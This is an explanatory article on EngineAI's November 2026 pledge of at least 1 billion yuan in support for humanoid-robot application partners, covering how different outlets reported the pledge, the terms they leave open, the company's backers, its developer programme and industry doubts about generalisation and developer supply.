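# EngineAI's 1 Billion Yuan Pledge to Partners Developing Uses for Humanoid Robots

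## What was promised on 25 November 2026, and by whom

EngineAI (众擎) is a Chinese company based in Shenzhen that develops and builds humanoid robots. On 25 November 2026, at the company's first Worldwide Developer Conference, founder and chief executive Zhao Tongyang announced that EngineAI and industry funds would give at least 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) of support to partners who develop commercial uses for its robots. A partner here is an outside company, university or institute that builds software, parts, services or applications for a maker's machines. An industry fund is an investment fund, often backed by state or corporate money, that buys stakes in firms in one chosen industry.

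Humanoid robots belong to a wider field called embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. In July, Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) put the growth of China's embodied AI sector at more than 50 percent a year. It also quoted Gan Xiaobin, an industry ministry official, who expected Chinese firms to build over 100,000 humanoids in 2026. Zhao's pledge concerns what these robots will be used for.

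*Chinese humanoid robot maker, funds pledge at least 1b yuan* (Tao, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, gave the fullest English account. The money is for joint projects involving technology companies, universities and research institutes. Zhao told the audience that some of them had code but no robot to run it on, while others had a working product but no customer. EngineAI would provide them with engineering help and access to its robots, data and computing resources. Once a partner had an application to demonstrate, the company could introduce it to customers with the same problem. Zhao added that investment would give both sides a long-term stake in each other's success.

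### How the reports worded it

Four outlets described the pledge within three days of the speech, and their versions do not quite match.

Tao first wrote of "industry funds" and then said "the fund" would support joint projects, implying a single fund. The Chinese reports mention no such fund. Ao Jin of STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, filed a short item on the afternoon of the speech, which the finance portal Eastmoney (东方财富网) carried as *众擎机器人：将联合河南省投资集团等，为生态伙伴提供不少于10亿元的产业支持* (2026). Ao wrote of "industrial support" (产业支持) and named the other contributors, which Tao had not done: Henan Investment Group, Oriza (元禾辰坤) "and others". The support would go to "outstanding" partners, with priority for technology companies, universities and research institutes that help develop commercial uses.

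A day later, the business outlet Bohu Finance quoted Zhao directly in an article on the portal NetEase, 网易's *从技术深耕到生态共创，众擎携手产业伙伴探索具身智能规模化路径* (2026). He said that EngineAI would join with "industry-chain funds such as" the two that Ao named, and that the support would be "no less than the 1-billion level" (不少于10亿级别). Both phrases are looser than the headlines. "Level" makes the figure closer to an order of magnitude than a minimum, and "such as" leaves open whether the two bodies are the contributors or only examples of the kind of contributor EngineAI has in mind. People talk loosely on stage, so one spoken sentence shouldn't be given too much weight, but this version is the closest to what Zhao said there. A few paragraphs later, Bohu Finance itself dropped "no less than" and wrote of support on a scale of 1 billion.

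The most detailed account, 网易's *人形机器人开发者集合！众擎开放大小脑，10亿产业级生态支持计划也来了* (2026), came on 27 November from Yan Lin of the technology outlet QbitAI, also on NetEase. Unlike the other three, Yan gave a time frame. EngineAI plans to provide 1 billion yuan of "industrial-grade support" over the next five years, through industry funds and the Engine Plan, the partner programme it launched in October 2026. According to Yan, the purpose is to get a scheme called CoRun going, in which one team continues another's robot development work.

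Yan also listed what partners can hope for, and the list is much broader than investment in commercial applications:

- Developers get tutorials, toolkits, training examples and hackathons, along with sessions on real robots in various cities.
- Research teams can apply to borrow a machine, and after an assessment may receive one as a donation. They can also run joint projects and set up laboratories with EngineAI.
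- Universities and colleges get practical courses, teacher training, competitions and certificates of skill.
- Companies close to a product can get a trial robot for a proof of concept, then shared sales leads and perhaps lease financing. EngineAI will put the best of them in touch with its own direct investment arm and with the industry-chain funds.

If QbitAI's account is right, "fund" is a misleading word for most of the 1 billion yuan. The pledge looks like a package of teaching, loans of equipment, business introductions and, for a few selected partners, the chance of an investment. A fund that meets a partner can still decline to invest, so part of the 1 billion yuan may be a forecast of what the funds will decide later.

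EngineAI's press release does not open with the pledge. The English version, EngineAI's *One Person Goes Fast, a Group Goes Far* (2026), went out on 29 November and opens with the conference. The Chinese version, 众擎机器人's *独行快，众行远* (2026), followed a day later. Its first sentence turns to the products the company launched at the event, beginning with two foundation models for robots (large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks) and a system for industrial inspection.

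### What the reports leave out

On the pledge itself, all four accounts rest on what EngineAI's own people told the conference. They leave most of the terms open.

- Nobody has published how much each party will pay. EngineAI, Henan Investment Group and Oriza might each contribute a third, or one of them nearly everything, and the "others" have no names.
- It is unclear whether the funds are bound to anything. Zhao spoke of what the company "will" do together with them, and neither of the two reports from 25 November quotes anyone at either fund.
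- The split between cash and help in kind is missing, and so is the method for valuing the help. Zhang (张, 2026), in *一脚踹翻CEO的众擎机器人，野心藏不住了*, gives a starting price of 180,000 yuan for the T800, EngineAI's full-size humanoid. At that price the whole billion equals about 5,500 robots. If EngineAI counts lent or donated machines at list price, and builds them for less, the support will cost it less than the headline figure.
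- The five-year period appears only in QbitAI's account, without a start date or a schedule. Spread evenly, it would come to 200 million yuan a year, or a little under $30 million.
- Partners must be "outstanding", and some forms of help depend on an assessment. The reports do not give the criteria or say who applies them.
- The Engine Plan is older than the pledge. Some of the billion may be help that EngineAI had already offered in October.

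These gaps are not unusual for a conference speech, since companies often announce the size of a programme before they publish its rules. But they mean that "at least 1 billion yuan" is for now one party's statement of what several parties intend, and is less firm than the size of a fund that has closed and begun to invest.

### The dollar figure

Tao mistakenly converted the sum to $210 million. It is about $147 million at the rate Xinhua used in July, when it equated 1.2 trillion yuan with $176.7 billion (6.79 yuan to the dollar). In June, *Humanoid robot maker EngineAI files for a Hong Kong IPO* (Dina, 2026) equated 10 billion yuan with $1.5 billion, which puts 1 billion yuan at about $150 million.

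About $150 million is a safe round figure for the pledge. For $210 million to be correct, a dollar would have to buy only 4.76 yuan, which means the yuan would have had to gain more than 40 percent against the dollar between July and November. The official rate for 25 November might change the result by a few million dollars in either direction, but ordinary currency movement cannot explain a gap of $60 million.

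### EngineAI and its founder

Zhao comes from Nanyang, a city in Henan province, and founded several robot companies before EngineAI. Wang (王, 2026) describes them in *被自家机器人踹飞后，众擎创始人赵同阳回应：技术确实进化到这种程度了*. Zhao started two between 2016 and 2018, and both failed when funding tightened. He started a third in 2019, which became known in the industry for a robot dog, Dogotix. He Xiaopeng, the founder of the electric car maker XPeng, bought that company in 2020, and the two men set up a new robotics firm, Pengxing (鹏行智能). Zhao built a team of about 400 people there, spread across Silicon Valley, Beijing and Shenzhen, which worked first on a robot horse and then on a two-legged humanoid. In 2023 Zhao left XPeng over disagreements and registered EngineAI.

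The company dates its founding to October 2023 in its trade-fair profile, IFA Berlin's *EngineAI Robotics Technology*. The break with XPeng does not seem to have been bitter, or at least it did not stop people and money from following Zhao. According to headlines collected on the technology site DoNews' page *众擎机器人*, former XPeng vice-president Chen Yonghai became EngineAI's president of operations in January 2026. The headlines also include April reports that Li Liyun, the head of XPeng's autonomous driving centre, would join EngineAI. At the November conference, Li presented EngineAI's technology as its chief technology officer.

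Three products matter most here. Zhang gives these prices; the dollar amounts use the July exchange rate.

| Model | Type | Price in yuan | In dollars, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA01 | Two-legged robot, the entry model | 38,500 | 5,700 |
| PM01 | Lightweight humanoid | 88,000 | 13,000 |
| T800 | Full-size humanoid, 1.73 metres tall | from 180,000 | 26,500 |

By Zhang's account, professional two-legged robots cost more than 300,000 yuan before the SA01, which sold for far less. The PM01 went on sale in December 2024 in a commercial and an educational version. Outsiders program such robots with a software development kit (SDK), a set of tools and interfaces for writing applications without taking apart the machine's own control software. EngineAI is opening its SDK to developers worldwide under the Engine Plan. In July 2025, before that plan, the company was already promoting a model of "open-source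 hardware + ecosystem profit-sharing".

EngineAI is best known for its videos. In 2025 a clip of the PM01 doing a front flip spread widely. That December the company posted another, in which a T800 kicks Zhao to the floor. It drew over 100 million views within a day, along with accusations of staging and clever editing. Zhao responded in August 2026 at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, where, Wang reported, he insisted that the technology really was that advanced. He said his team had told him that the robot's joints reached a peak torque of 450 newton-metres, about what a small car's engine delivers, and he had wanted to feel it. He said that the kick hurt and that he was pleased. This is the founder's own account of his product, and it does not establish how much the video was edited.

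In July 2026 the company added to its public spectacles by starting a fighting league for humanoid robots, URKL, whose opening night drew more than 30 million viewers across the platforms that carried it. Zhao says only about 10 percent of the company's resources go into fighting. He wants the rest to go toward getting robots into businesses, factories and homes, which the November pledge is supposed to speed up.

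EngineAI has completed eight funding rounds in less than three years, by Zhang's count. Two of them, announced together in July 2025, raised nearly 1 billion yuan. TechIntelPro's *EngineAI Raises Nearly RMB 1 Billion for Humanoid Robotics Innovation* (2025) names the lead investors as the online retailer JD.com and Rockets Capital, which is backed by XPeng. CATL Capital also took part. That same month, the company denied a rumour that it had stopped production, saying it was raising output and hiring.

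The next large round closed in April 2026 and raised $200 million. Its lead investors were Henan Investment Group's Huirong fund and Luxshare Precision, an electronics manufacturer that also uses T800s in one of its factories. The round valued EngineAI at more than 10 billion yuan, or about $1.5 billion.

One billion yuan is roughly what EngineAI raised in its two 2025 rounds combined, about three quarters of what it raised in April 2026, and up to a tenth of its valuation in that round. A three-year-old company that is also building factories would struggle to pay that much alone, even over five years. That is presumably why Zhao mentioned the funds, and it makes their share the most important of the missing terms.

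On 1 June 2026 EngineAI opened a 12,000-square-metre plant in Shenzhen and began shipping the first T800s. EngineAI says each robot must pass 79 inspections and 46 simulations of working conditions before delivery. A second plant, in Henan's capital Zhengzhou, produced its first T800s on 24 July.

EngineAI may also be preparing to go public. On 12 June Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had filed confidentially for an initial public offering in Hong Kong. Dina, who relayed the report, named China International Capital Corp and Citic Securities as the banks working on the offering. A confidential filing lets a company show its draft prospectus to the exchange and the regulator before the public sees it, so outsiders do not get from it the audited figures for revenue, losses and cash that they would need to judge EngineAI's promise of 1 billion yuan.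 In mid-October Zhang was still describing the application as market talk.

A company that hopes to list its shares has an interest in showing investors a growing number of partners. This doesn't make the pledge insincere, but it gives EngineAI a reason to announce a large figure early.

### The two named backers

The two bodies that Zhao called industry-chain funds are a provincial investment company and a fund manager, not funds themselves. Each can draw on more than one source of money, and Zhao did not specify which sources they would use.

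Henan Investment Group is the state-owned investment company of Henan province and owns the Huirong fund, which co-led EngineAI's April round. Yu (于, 2026), in *深论丨“豫”见人形机器人新名片*, a commentary in the province's official newspaper, explains the group's role in local policy. Henan used to attract companies with cheap land and tax breaks. It now also buys stakes in them through industry funds, sharing the risk and the profit. The group has spread its AI investments along the supply chain. It owns part of MetaX (沐曦), a Chinese maker of graphics processors, and has invested in the computing firm Jiliu (基流科技). It has also backed two companies that build applications, EngineAI and the speech-recognition company Unisound. Because Yu's commentary promotes the province, its forecasts are less reliable than its list of holdings, which is factual.

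The province gets industry in return. Zeng, Yang and Qi (曾, 杨 and 齐, 2026), in *首批“河南造”众擎T800人形机器人正式下线*, report that Henan Investment Group invested in EngineAI together with two investment groups from Zhengzhou and one from the city of Luoyang, then helped bring the company's global production base to Zhengzhou. A manager at the Huirong fund told them that the group would next connect EngineAI with large Henan manufacturers, including a bearing maker and a mining machinery maker, to work together on robot parts.

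So one of the two named backers already held shares in EngineAI when Zhao made his announcement. It gains if EngineAI's partners succeed, which gives it a good reason to support them but also means it isn't a neutral judge of the robots. The group's past investments suggest that it may also prefer partners willing to open an office or a plant in Henan, though no report of the pledge mentions such a condition.

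Oriza's role is less clear, because the coverage gives little more than its name. 元禾辰坤 is a fund manager in the Oriza group of Suzhou, a manufacturing city near Shanghai. The group grew out of the state investment business of the Suzhou Industrial Park. The fund manager has mainly run funds of funds, which invest in other funds and let those funds pick the companies. If Oriza does the same here, its money would reach robot developers through another fund, which would choose start-ups by its own rules and judgment. Oriza could also invest directly alongside EngineAI.

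## Why EngineAI says it needs outside partners

In making the case for the pledge, Zhao told the conference that every industry has thousands of customers, who all want something different. According to Bohu Finance, he called this demand large and scattered (庞大而分散) and said that one company, or even several, would struggle to meet it. A factory alone may want a robot to carry goods, assemble parts, load machines or make inspection rounds. Traffic management, shops and homes each present their own technical problems and require knowledge that people in the trade have and robot makers mostly lack.

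From this Zhao concludes that EngineAI does not need to enter every industry itself. People who run warehouses or manage traffic know which jobs in their fields suit a robot. EngineAI would supply a general-purpose machine, and its partners would use their knowledge of the trade to turn it into a product, win their own customers and keep what they earn. Zhao expects 2027 to be the key year for the move from mass production to commercial use. As Yan reported the argument, mass production shows whether a company can build every robot well, but it takes commercial use to show whether the company can serve every customer well.

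Zhao gave two examples of this. At a Luxshare factory in Suzhou, engineers connected the T800 to the plant's management system so that the robot could receive an order, fetch materials and deliver them. Duolun Technology used the T800 and the PM01 to direct traffic and teach road safety. Both jobs require walking and balance, but the factory's ordering system and traffic signals are each relevant to only one of them, so a maker that wanted both markets would have to do much of the work twice.

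Li Qinglin, who represents TurkeyBro, a community for engineers working on embodied AI, also told Tao that one maker working alone would have trouble covering so many industries, even with 10 billion yuan to spend. Investors valued EngineAI at roughly that amount in April. Li didn't estimate what an application costs, so the claim is an experienced person's impression.

Even if 10 billion yuan is too little for one maker, 1 billion may be enough for its partners because they don't start from nothing. A logistics software company already has warehouse customers and employees who understand warehouses. EngineAI would have to pay for both if it worked alone. With a partner, it only has to supply what the partner lacks, which may be a test robot and technical support.

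### Are applications the missing piece?

Pan Wenqiang of Flykor, a company that adapts robots for particular uses, told Tao, "What humanoid robots lack most right now are real-world applications." Pan thinks every application needs at least manufacturers to supply the machines, developers to adapt the software to the job, and service providers to keep the robots working after delivery. In Pan's view, these businesses get further by cooperating than by each trying to do everything.

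Pan and Li both have an interest in this being true. Flykor sells the kind of adaptation work that the pledge would pay for, and TurkeyBro serves the engineers who would do it. But Zhang, who is much more sceptical about EngineAI's business, starts from a similar premise. Zhang wrote in October that a robot's ability to walk, balance and grasp is no longer its maker's only protection from competitors. In Zhang's view, good hardware gets a company into the market, but its success there depends on the uses people find for that hardware. Zhang sees EngineAI's long-term aim as becoming the Android or iOS of humanoid robots. The owners of those phone operating systems let outsiders write most of the apps.

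"Robots lack applications" could mean two things. Today's robots may already be able to do many useful jobs, but nobody has adapted them to those jobs yet. Or the robots may not be good enough at most jobs to be worth buying. Support for partners helps a great deal in the first case but much less in the second, because partners would keep running into the same limits of the machine. Pan's remark fits either reading, while Zhao's argument holds only if the first is at least partly right.

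Shi Fan, an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the National University of Singapore, compared EngineAI's approach with open-source development at Chinese AI companies, several of which let anyone download and adapt their models. Researchers in Shi's field already use open-source tools to control and train robots. Shi said that sharing such tools lets more teams build on existing work and enlarges the community that knows the manufacturer's platform. That larger community is the commercial reason for a manufacturer to share its tools, since an engineer who has spent a year learning EngineAI's software has some reason to choose its robot for the next project.

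When asked whether an open ecosystem could bring a breakthrough closer, Shi said it would "definitely speed things up". Of the three, Shi has the least obvious stake in the pledge. The comparison with AI models is limited, however, because a developer can copy a language model for almost nothing and test a change in minutes, whereas a T800 costs at least 180,000 yuan and can break in a failed test. For robotics to benefit from openness in the same way, someone has to provide the robots as well as the code. This is probably the best argument for funding partners instead of only publishing software.

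At the same conference, EngineAI also launched its own inspection system, in which a robot plans its route through a plant, takes the lift, checks equipment and reports faults. Partners may find it a useful model for building a complete product, but it might also compete with any that had hoped to sell inspection robots.

### What the Engine Plan opens to outsiders

EngineAI courted developers well before it launched the Engine Plan. In its company timeline, EngineAI describes the SA01 of July 2024 as its first open-source platform and the PM01 of that December as an open-source humanoid. In June 2025 the company published technical materials that, according to its press release (EngineAI, 2025), range from the robot's modular architecture to its control software. In the same release, Zhao called open-sourcing "an ecosystem-building effort." EngineAI also offers researchers and developers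 an open-source edition of the T800, priced case by case, according to *EngineAI taking orders for ‘worker robot’*, an article on a Shenzhen government site.

The October 2026 plan combined these efforts and added to them. Zhao Feiyu, who runs EngineAI's work with partners (and is not the founder), divides it into developer support, research cooperation, training and commercial partnerships, which is why the November pledge mixes tutorials, borrowed robots, college courses and sales leads. Other makers have similar ideas. In September the consumer robot brand Qiyuan (启元) announced its own five-year, 1 billion yuan programme, as 中华网's *未来5年投入10亿元！启元机器人共建消费级机器人生态* (2026) reported.

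According to Zhang, the SDK has two levels. The simpler one lets developers build a function for a particular setting without understanding the underlying technology. For example, a program might set the robot's destination while EngineAI's software handles the walking. The deeper level gives developers access to low-level interfaces, complete deployment code and a reusable framework. A university group that wanted to replace EngineAI's walking method with its own would need this second level.

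Both come with simulation assets, the digital models a developer needs to test a program on a virtual robot. Developers move a program to a real machine once it works in simulation, which reduces damage to hardware and danger to people.

EngineAI's models and data are less finished. The company said in October that it would gradually open its motion-control framework and the weights of its robot models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and usually adapt it. EngineAI also promised to release two datasets in the fourth quarter of 2026, one with 1,000 hours recorded from a first-person viewpoint and one with ten hours recorded on real robots. At the November conference it promised more items, including the weights of a new movement model called EngineAI-BFM.

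| Material | Status in the October and November reports |
|---|---|
| Architecture and control materials | Released in June 2025 |
| SDK, both levels, with simulation assets | Opened under the Engine Plan in October 2026 |
| Motion-control framework and robot model weights | To open gradually, no date |
| First-person data (1,000 hours) and real-robot data (10 hours) | Promised for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
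| EngineAI-BFM weights and interface | Planned |
| Human movement dataset | Planned |
| Interfaces for perception, movement and obstacle avoidance | Planned |

The tools are further along than the models and the data. According to the headline of Yan's article, EngineAI is opening both the robot's "brain" and its "cerebellum", the Chinese industry's terms for the software that reasons and the software that moves the body. A day earlier, Bohu Finance wrote only that the company "plans to" open the movement model and its data. EngineAI has until the quarter ends on 31 December to release the promised datasets.

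Neither Zhang nor Bohu Finance names a licence for any of this material, and for a partner the licence may matter as much as the release date. Some licences allow research but forbid commercial use, which would make model weights of little use to a start-up that wants to sell a product. A licence could also restrict the software to EngineAI's own robots or require developers to publish their improvements, and companies use the word "open" for all of these arrangements.

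The two datasets also differ greatly in size. First-person recordings cost less because a person can wear a camera while doing ordinary work, whereas recording on real robots takes machines, operators and repairs. Ten hours is enough for 300 attempts at a two-minute task, which would help a team check that its software reads the data correctly but would do little to train a general skill. EngineAI says it used 50,000 hours of human movement data for its own latest model. Partners will therefore depend on the company's trained models, or on data they collect themselves, for some time.

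### From code to a customer

Zhao described several kinds of help. To see how they fit together, suppose five engineers have written software that lets a humanoid deliver parcels inside an office building. They have no robot, no customer and very little money.

They begin with the SDK and the simulation assets, which take time but little money. Their virtual robot learns to pick up a parcel at reception, carry it down a corridor and put it on the right desk. Then they need a real robot, which they cannot afford to buy. Yan thinks whether many ideas continue or stop depends on access to a robot for repeated testing.

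Access to a robot depends on which strand an applicant falls under. Research teams can apply to borrow one, and companies can get one for a proof of concept (a small test of whether the idea works for a real user) once EngineAI has assessed the project. Individual developers are mostly limited to public events. The five engineers would do better to register a company or work with a professor, because an afternoon with a robot at a public event will show them what is wrong with their software, but they will need weeks to fix it.

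Engineering help matters most at this stage, because a program that works in simulation often fails on the robot. The floor is more slippery, the parcel is heavier on one side, or the camera image arrives a fraction of a second late. EngineAI's engineers have seen many of these problems before, and Zhao promised to pass on ten years of this experience "hand in hand" (手把手).

Once the robot can deliver parcels reliably enough to demonstrate, EngineAI can introduce the team to customers with the same problem, perhaps a company that manages office towers. EngineAI and the team can share sales leads and improve the product together. EngineAI is also exploring lease financing, which would let the customer pay by the month instead of buying several robots at once. That could matter a lot for a first sale, since a building manager may be willing to try a robot for six months but not to own one. The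 robots will also need repairs after the sale, which Pan's service providers would handle.

Investment, whether from EngineAI's own arm or from the outside funds, is reserved for a few selected partners. According to STAR Market Daily, the purpose is to build long-term relationships by combining industrial cooperation with investment. In principle, if EngineAI owns part of the delivery start-up, it gains when the start-up's business grows and has less reason to copy the product. EngineAI also has some experience of setting up funds. It joined with others to create one for embodied AI in Henan, according to the Securities Times headline *众擎机器人等在河南新设具身智能股权投资基金*. Zhao did not name that fund as part of the pledge.

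Neither of Zhao's two examples covers this whole path. Luxshare owns the factory where its T800s work and is also one of EngineAI's investors, so it needed no introduction to a customer and no investment from EngineAI. Its example shows that a large company can use the robot to address a problem of its own, but whether a small team with good code can get as far will depend on how generous EngineAI is at each assessment.

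### CoRun and the co-creation unit

The five engineers would also benefit from building on existing work. Under EngineAI's CoRun scheme, one team takes over a result that another team has already achieved on a real robot and develops it further. Later teams can use the existing versions and their test results to decide where to begin.

In robotics this is harder than it sounds, because much of what a team learns never gets into the code. The team finds out by trial and error which settings to adjust, which movements tend to go wrong and under what conditions a test succeeds repeatedly. If it publishes only the program, the next team has to relearn all of this. CoRun is supposed to pass on that experience along with the code.

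EngineAI also proposed a way to count such handovers. Open-source programmers often judge a project by its downloads, or by the "stars" that users give it on code-sharing sites. These measures show how widely the code has spread but not whether anyone got it to work, which is the hard part with robots. EngineAI therefore counts co-creation units (CoRunits). A new team creates one by independently reproducing an existing result on a real robot and then adding a contribution that has passed verification.

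Suppose the five engineers publish their delivery skill and a thousand people download it. The downloads produce no co-creation units. A second team then installs the skill on its own T800 and gets the robot to deliver parcels along a corridor, as the first team did. There is still no unit, because the second team has added nothing to the result. It then teaches the robot to call a lift, ride to another floor and finish the delivery there. Once tests on the real robot confirm that this works, the two teams have produced one unit. A third team that reproduces the lift version and adds a verified way of opening doors produces a second.

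The lift ride would not have counted if the second team had shown it only in simulation. An improvement by the original five to their own software would not have counted either, because the definition requires a new team.

In Yan's example, one team gets a T800 to perform a dance routine, and another reproduces it and makes the robot steadier when it turns. This counts as one unit, as the lift example does, although the lift work would be worth more to most building managers. The count measures whether work passes successfully from one team to another, not how much the work is worth or whether anyone buys the result. It could also reward people for splitting one improvement into several small ones. Much will depend on who does the verifying and how large an addition has to be, neither of which the definition specifies.

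Still, the count of co-creation units is a more demanding measure than downloads, and it puts some pressure on EngineAI, because a second team can only reproduce a result if its robot behaves like the first team's. Zhao said that 2 to 5 percent of the problems from the development stage appear only in large-scale production. A hundred robots may all work well, but one or two in a thousand behave oddly. Joints also wear with use, so the same robot can change over time. If good teams kept failing to reproduce each other's work, the robots might be at fault, and a low count of co-creation units would be an early sign of that.

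### The loop that is supposed to follow

Zhao hopes this will eventually sustain itself. More partners would produce more applications. Robots working in more places would generate more operating data, such as records of what each robot sensed, what it did and whether it succeeded. Developers would use the data to improve the robots, and better robots would attract more partners. Economists call it a network effect when a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it.

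EngineAI described an earlier version of the loop at the World Robot Conference in August. According to Weng (翁, 2026) in *众擎全栈升级，WRC全球首发“仿人脑”具身智能引擎EngineAI Awaken*, the company's models lead to more data, the data improve the models, and mass production increases the amount of data. That version did not include partners. The November version puts them at the centre, which makes sense because a robot standing in a storeroom produces no useful data. The loop now also depends on people EngineAI does not control.

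By a rough calculation, a hundred robots each working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would produce 200,000 hours of operating data. That is four times the amount of human movement data behind EngineAI's latest model, and it would come from robots doing real jobs. No robot maker could easily pay to collect that much data, but customers with working applications would in effect pay for it.

For the loop to turn, several things have to be true.

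- Partners' robots must do regular work. A demonstration produces data for an afternoon, and a robot that needs constant supervision may cost the customer more than it saves. The loop therefore can't supply the first useful applications, because it needs them in order to start.
- Partners and their customers must share the data. A factory may not want recordings of its production line to leave the building, and a family may feel the same about its kitchen. The partner also has a commercial reason to hold back, since data from a hundred office towers may be its main advantage over the next delivery company. Zhao spoke of opening EngineAI's data to partners. The reports of his speech don't set out what partners must give in return.
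- What a robot learns in one job must help it in others. Records of a T800 walking through a crowd could improve its balance everywhere. Records of it directing traffic will probably teach it little about picking up a parcel. And a robot that walks the same corridor for a year collects a lot of hours but not much variety.
- More data must actually make the robots better. EngineAI reports that success in its own tests rose from 56.7 to 90 percent when it trained a model on ten times as much human movement data. This is encouraging, but operating data are messier than prepared recordings, and somebody has to sort out the failures and work out their causes.
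- The improvement must reach partners, and it must give them a reason to stay with EngineAI. Flykor also works with two of its competitors, Unitree and AgiBot, and can take what it learns about a job to either of them.

Data sharing and transfer between tasks seem to be the weakest of these. EngineAI may be able to collect some data without its partners, since it is building a training and demonstration base in Nanyang, according to Henan Daily's *河南具身智能持续上新* (2026). The base is meant to cover settings including manufacturing, medical assistance, farming and logistics. Its data would be less varied than data from a thousand customers, and EngineAI would have to pay for every hour of it.

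A more modest version of the loop doesn't require partners to hand over any recordings. Shi pointed out that each new use gives developers a chance to find a problem and solve it with the manufacturer. A partner might report, for example, that the robot's wrist overheats after forty parcels. If EngineAI fixes the wrist, every robot built afterwards is a little better, whatever job it does. This progress is slower than what Zhao described, and it depends on how many engineers respond to partners rather than on the amount of data, but it could begin with the first few dozen robots at work.

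## Why others doubt that such funding will work

Even that slower kind of progress needs robots that can do a job reliably and customers who will pay for the work. Several people in and around China's robot industry doubt that there are enough of either yet. None of them was discussing EngineAI's pledge, which Zhao had not yet announced. Wang Xingxing, the founder of EngineAI's larger rival Unitree, was explaining why his own robots were not yet widely used. Zhang was reviewing the Engine Plan. Wang Han, a partner at the investment firm Yaolin Capital, was commenting on robot makers that buy stakes in other companies.

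### Robots that fail when something changes

Wang Xingxing of Unitree spoke at the World Robot Conference in Beijing on 20 August 2026, the day after the company listed its shares in Shanghai. According to an edited transcript published by the technology site Leiphone, Chen Yuelin's *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲* (2026), he said that Unitree had worked with car factories since 2024 and that most of its AI staff were trying to get robots to do real work in factories and homes. He said the company had still not deployed them widely because they were slower than people and needed new training for every new task.

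He blamed poor generalisation, meaning that a robot cannot yet reliably do a task with objects or in places that its training did not cover. He said that many of today's models succeed nearly 100 percent of the time in one fixed setting when they have enough data from it. The success rate drops steeply if someone changes the object or moves the robot somewhere slightly different.

Robots that fail at a task usually do so in the last few centimetres or millimetres of a movement. A robot reaching for a box, for example, stops slightly off target and cannot correct the remaining error, so the whole task fails. Language models avoid this problem because their input and output are exact digital codes. A robot's model has to work through cameras and joints, and each step between it and the physical world can add error.

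Wang Xingxing proposed that this will have changed when, in about 80 percent of unfamiliar places, a robot can complete about 80 percent of the tasks that people give it in speech or writing. He expected robots to reach that level in two to three years if progress was fast, and in five or even ten if it was slow.

Passing would not make a robot ready to sell. It could still fail one task in five in the places where it did well. If it failed every task in all the other places, its overall success rate would be only 64 percent, which no warehouse would accept. But a partner could work on the remaining failures instead of teaching the robot each task from the beginning.

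This matters for the pledge. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the five engineers with the parcel robot spend 300,000 yuan collecting data and training it for one office building. If the robot generalises well, the second building might cost them 30,000 yuan, mostly for a map and a few days of checks. If it generalises badly, each further building would cost nearly 300,000. EngineAI's support could pay for the first building, but it would not make the others cheaper.

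### Do Wang Xingxing's forecasts fit together?

By October he had become more optimistic. At an industrial fair in Shanghai, he said that the turning point could come within a year or two, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026). He credited OpenAI's GPT-6, which Unitree was testing on its robots, and thought its successor might remove the remaining bottlenecks. He said his biggest mistake of the past decade or so was "not believing in AI enough".

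On 4 November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Unitree's Wang Xingxing called 2027 a very likely tipping point for the robot industry or its models. *宇树王兴兴：明年大概率是机器人行业的临界点*, a report for the financial outlet Yicai (Hu 胡, 2026), adds that Wang considered the world's best models "very close" to passing his test. Two weeks later, he told business leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that humanoids were near a breakthrough, but he still named generalisation as the biggest bottleneck (Cheng, Jin and Sun 成, 金 and 孙, 2026, *直击APEC|王兴兴：人形机器人已经临近技术突破临界点*).

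He explained the problem the same way in August and November, but he moved his forecast earlier and gave a reason for the change. Two to three years from August 2026 means August 2028 at the earliest, and a tipping point in 2027 would come at least eight months before that.

His Wuzhen speech also seems somewhat inconsistent, because in it he expected the problem of the "last few millimetres" to take another one to three years to solve, perhaps until late 2029. The two forecasts are compatible if a robot can pass his test before that problem is fully solved. He said that models already grasp and carry things fairly well but often fail at delicate work such as taking a phone apart or threading a needle. Such work could fall within the 20 percent of tasks that his test allows a robot to fail.

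He has also said that after a breakthrough, the technology would probably take another five to ten years to reach everyone, as the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in *具身智能2026下半场* (2026). His 2027 date is for better models, and a large market would come later.

Wang Xingxing runs a listed company whose shareholders like to hear that a breakthrough is near. He had less to gain from describing his robots' limits a day after the listing, so his account of the problem is more credible than the dates he predicts for a breakthrough. Hu also cautioned that the dates are only forecasts, and that a robot's high success rate at a fixed workstation does not show that it can work elsewhere.

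If the support runs for five years, as QbitAI reported, a breakthrough in 2027 would leave EngineAI's partners several years to build on much better robots. At the slow end of the August range, they would spend most or all of the money before the robots could generalise. Zhao's forecast is closer to the optimistic one. In August he expected the breakthrough within three years, and more and more families using humanoids in about five, Zhang reported.

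Another of Wang Xingxing's remarks in Wuzhen casts doubt on the data loop that Zhao hopes for. He said that Unitree could deploy a thousand or even ten thousand robots to collect data fairly cheaply, but that it lacked a way to use the data well and was wasting much of what it had. If EngineAI has the same problem, extra recordings from partners will not help much until its models learn more from each one.

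The best reply is that partners can choose jobs where little changes. A robot that carries materials along the same factory route every day needs thorough training for that route, which a partner would provide, but it doesn't need to pass an 80 percent test in unfamiliar places. On this view, poor generalisation makes partners more necessary, though it also limits them to fewer kinds of jobs and makes each new customer expensive. Unitree seems to agree, since it recruits partners too.

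Fast progress could hurt some partners too. Huxiu reported that investors expect upgrades to general AI models to wipe out the advantage of many specialised robot "brains". A start-up whose main asset is a robot trained for one task could lose its advantage the same way. A start-up that has connected its robots to a customer's ordering system and knows how the customer works would probably keep more of its value.

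### Too few people to build the applications

In mid-October, nearly six weeks before the pledge, Zhang argued on DoNews that the Engine Plan needs many developers and that humanoid robotics does not have them yet. This doubt would remain even if the robots improved quickly. Developers who join face a long process of adapting the code, models and data to a particular job, then testing and improving the result. Zhang warned that the plan may become a formality with little commercial value if EngineAI cannot attract enough of them.

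Zhang did not estimate how many developers there are or how many would be enough, but the buyers of today's robots give some idea of who they are. In *机器人行业订单揭秘*, Shen (沈, 2026) reported that about 70 percent of Unitree's humanoids went to universities, research institutes and the research departments of technology companies, and compared this business to selling shovels in a gold rush. Many of these buyers can program a humanoid, but their job is to publish results or train models. Turning a result into something a warehouse can use every day takes months of dull work on faults and maintenance, and a research group gets little credit for it.

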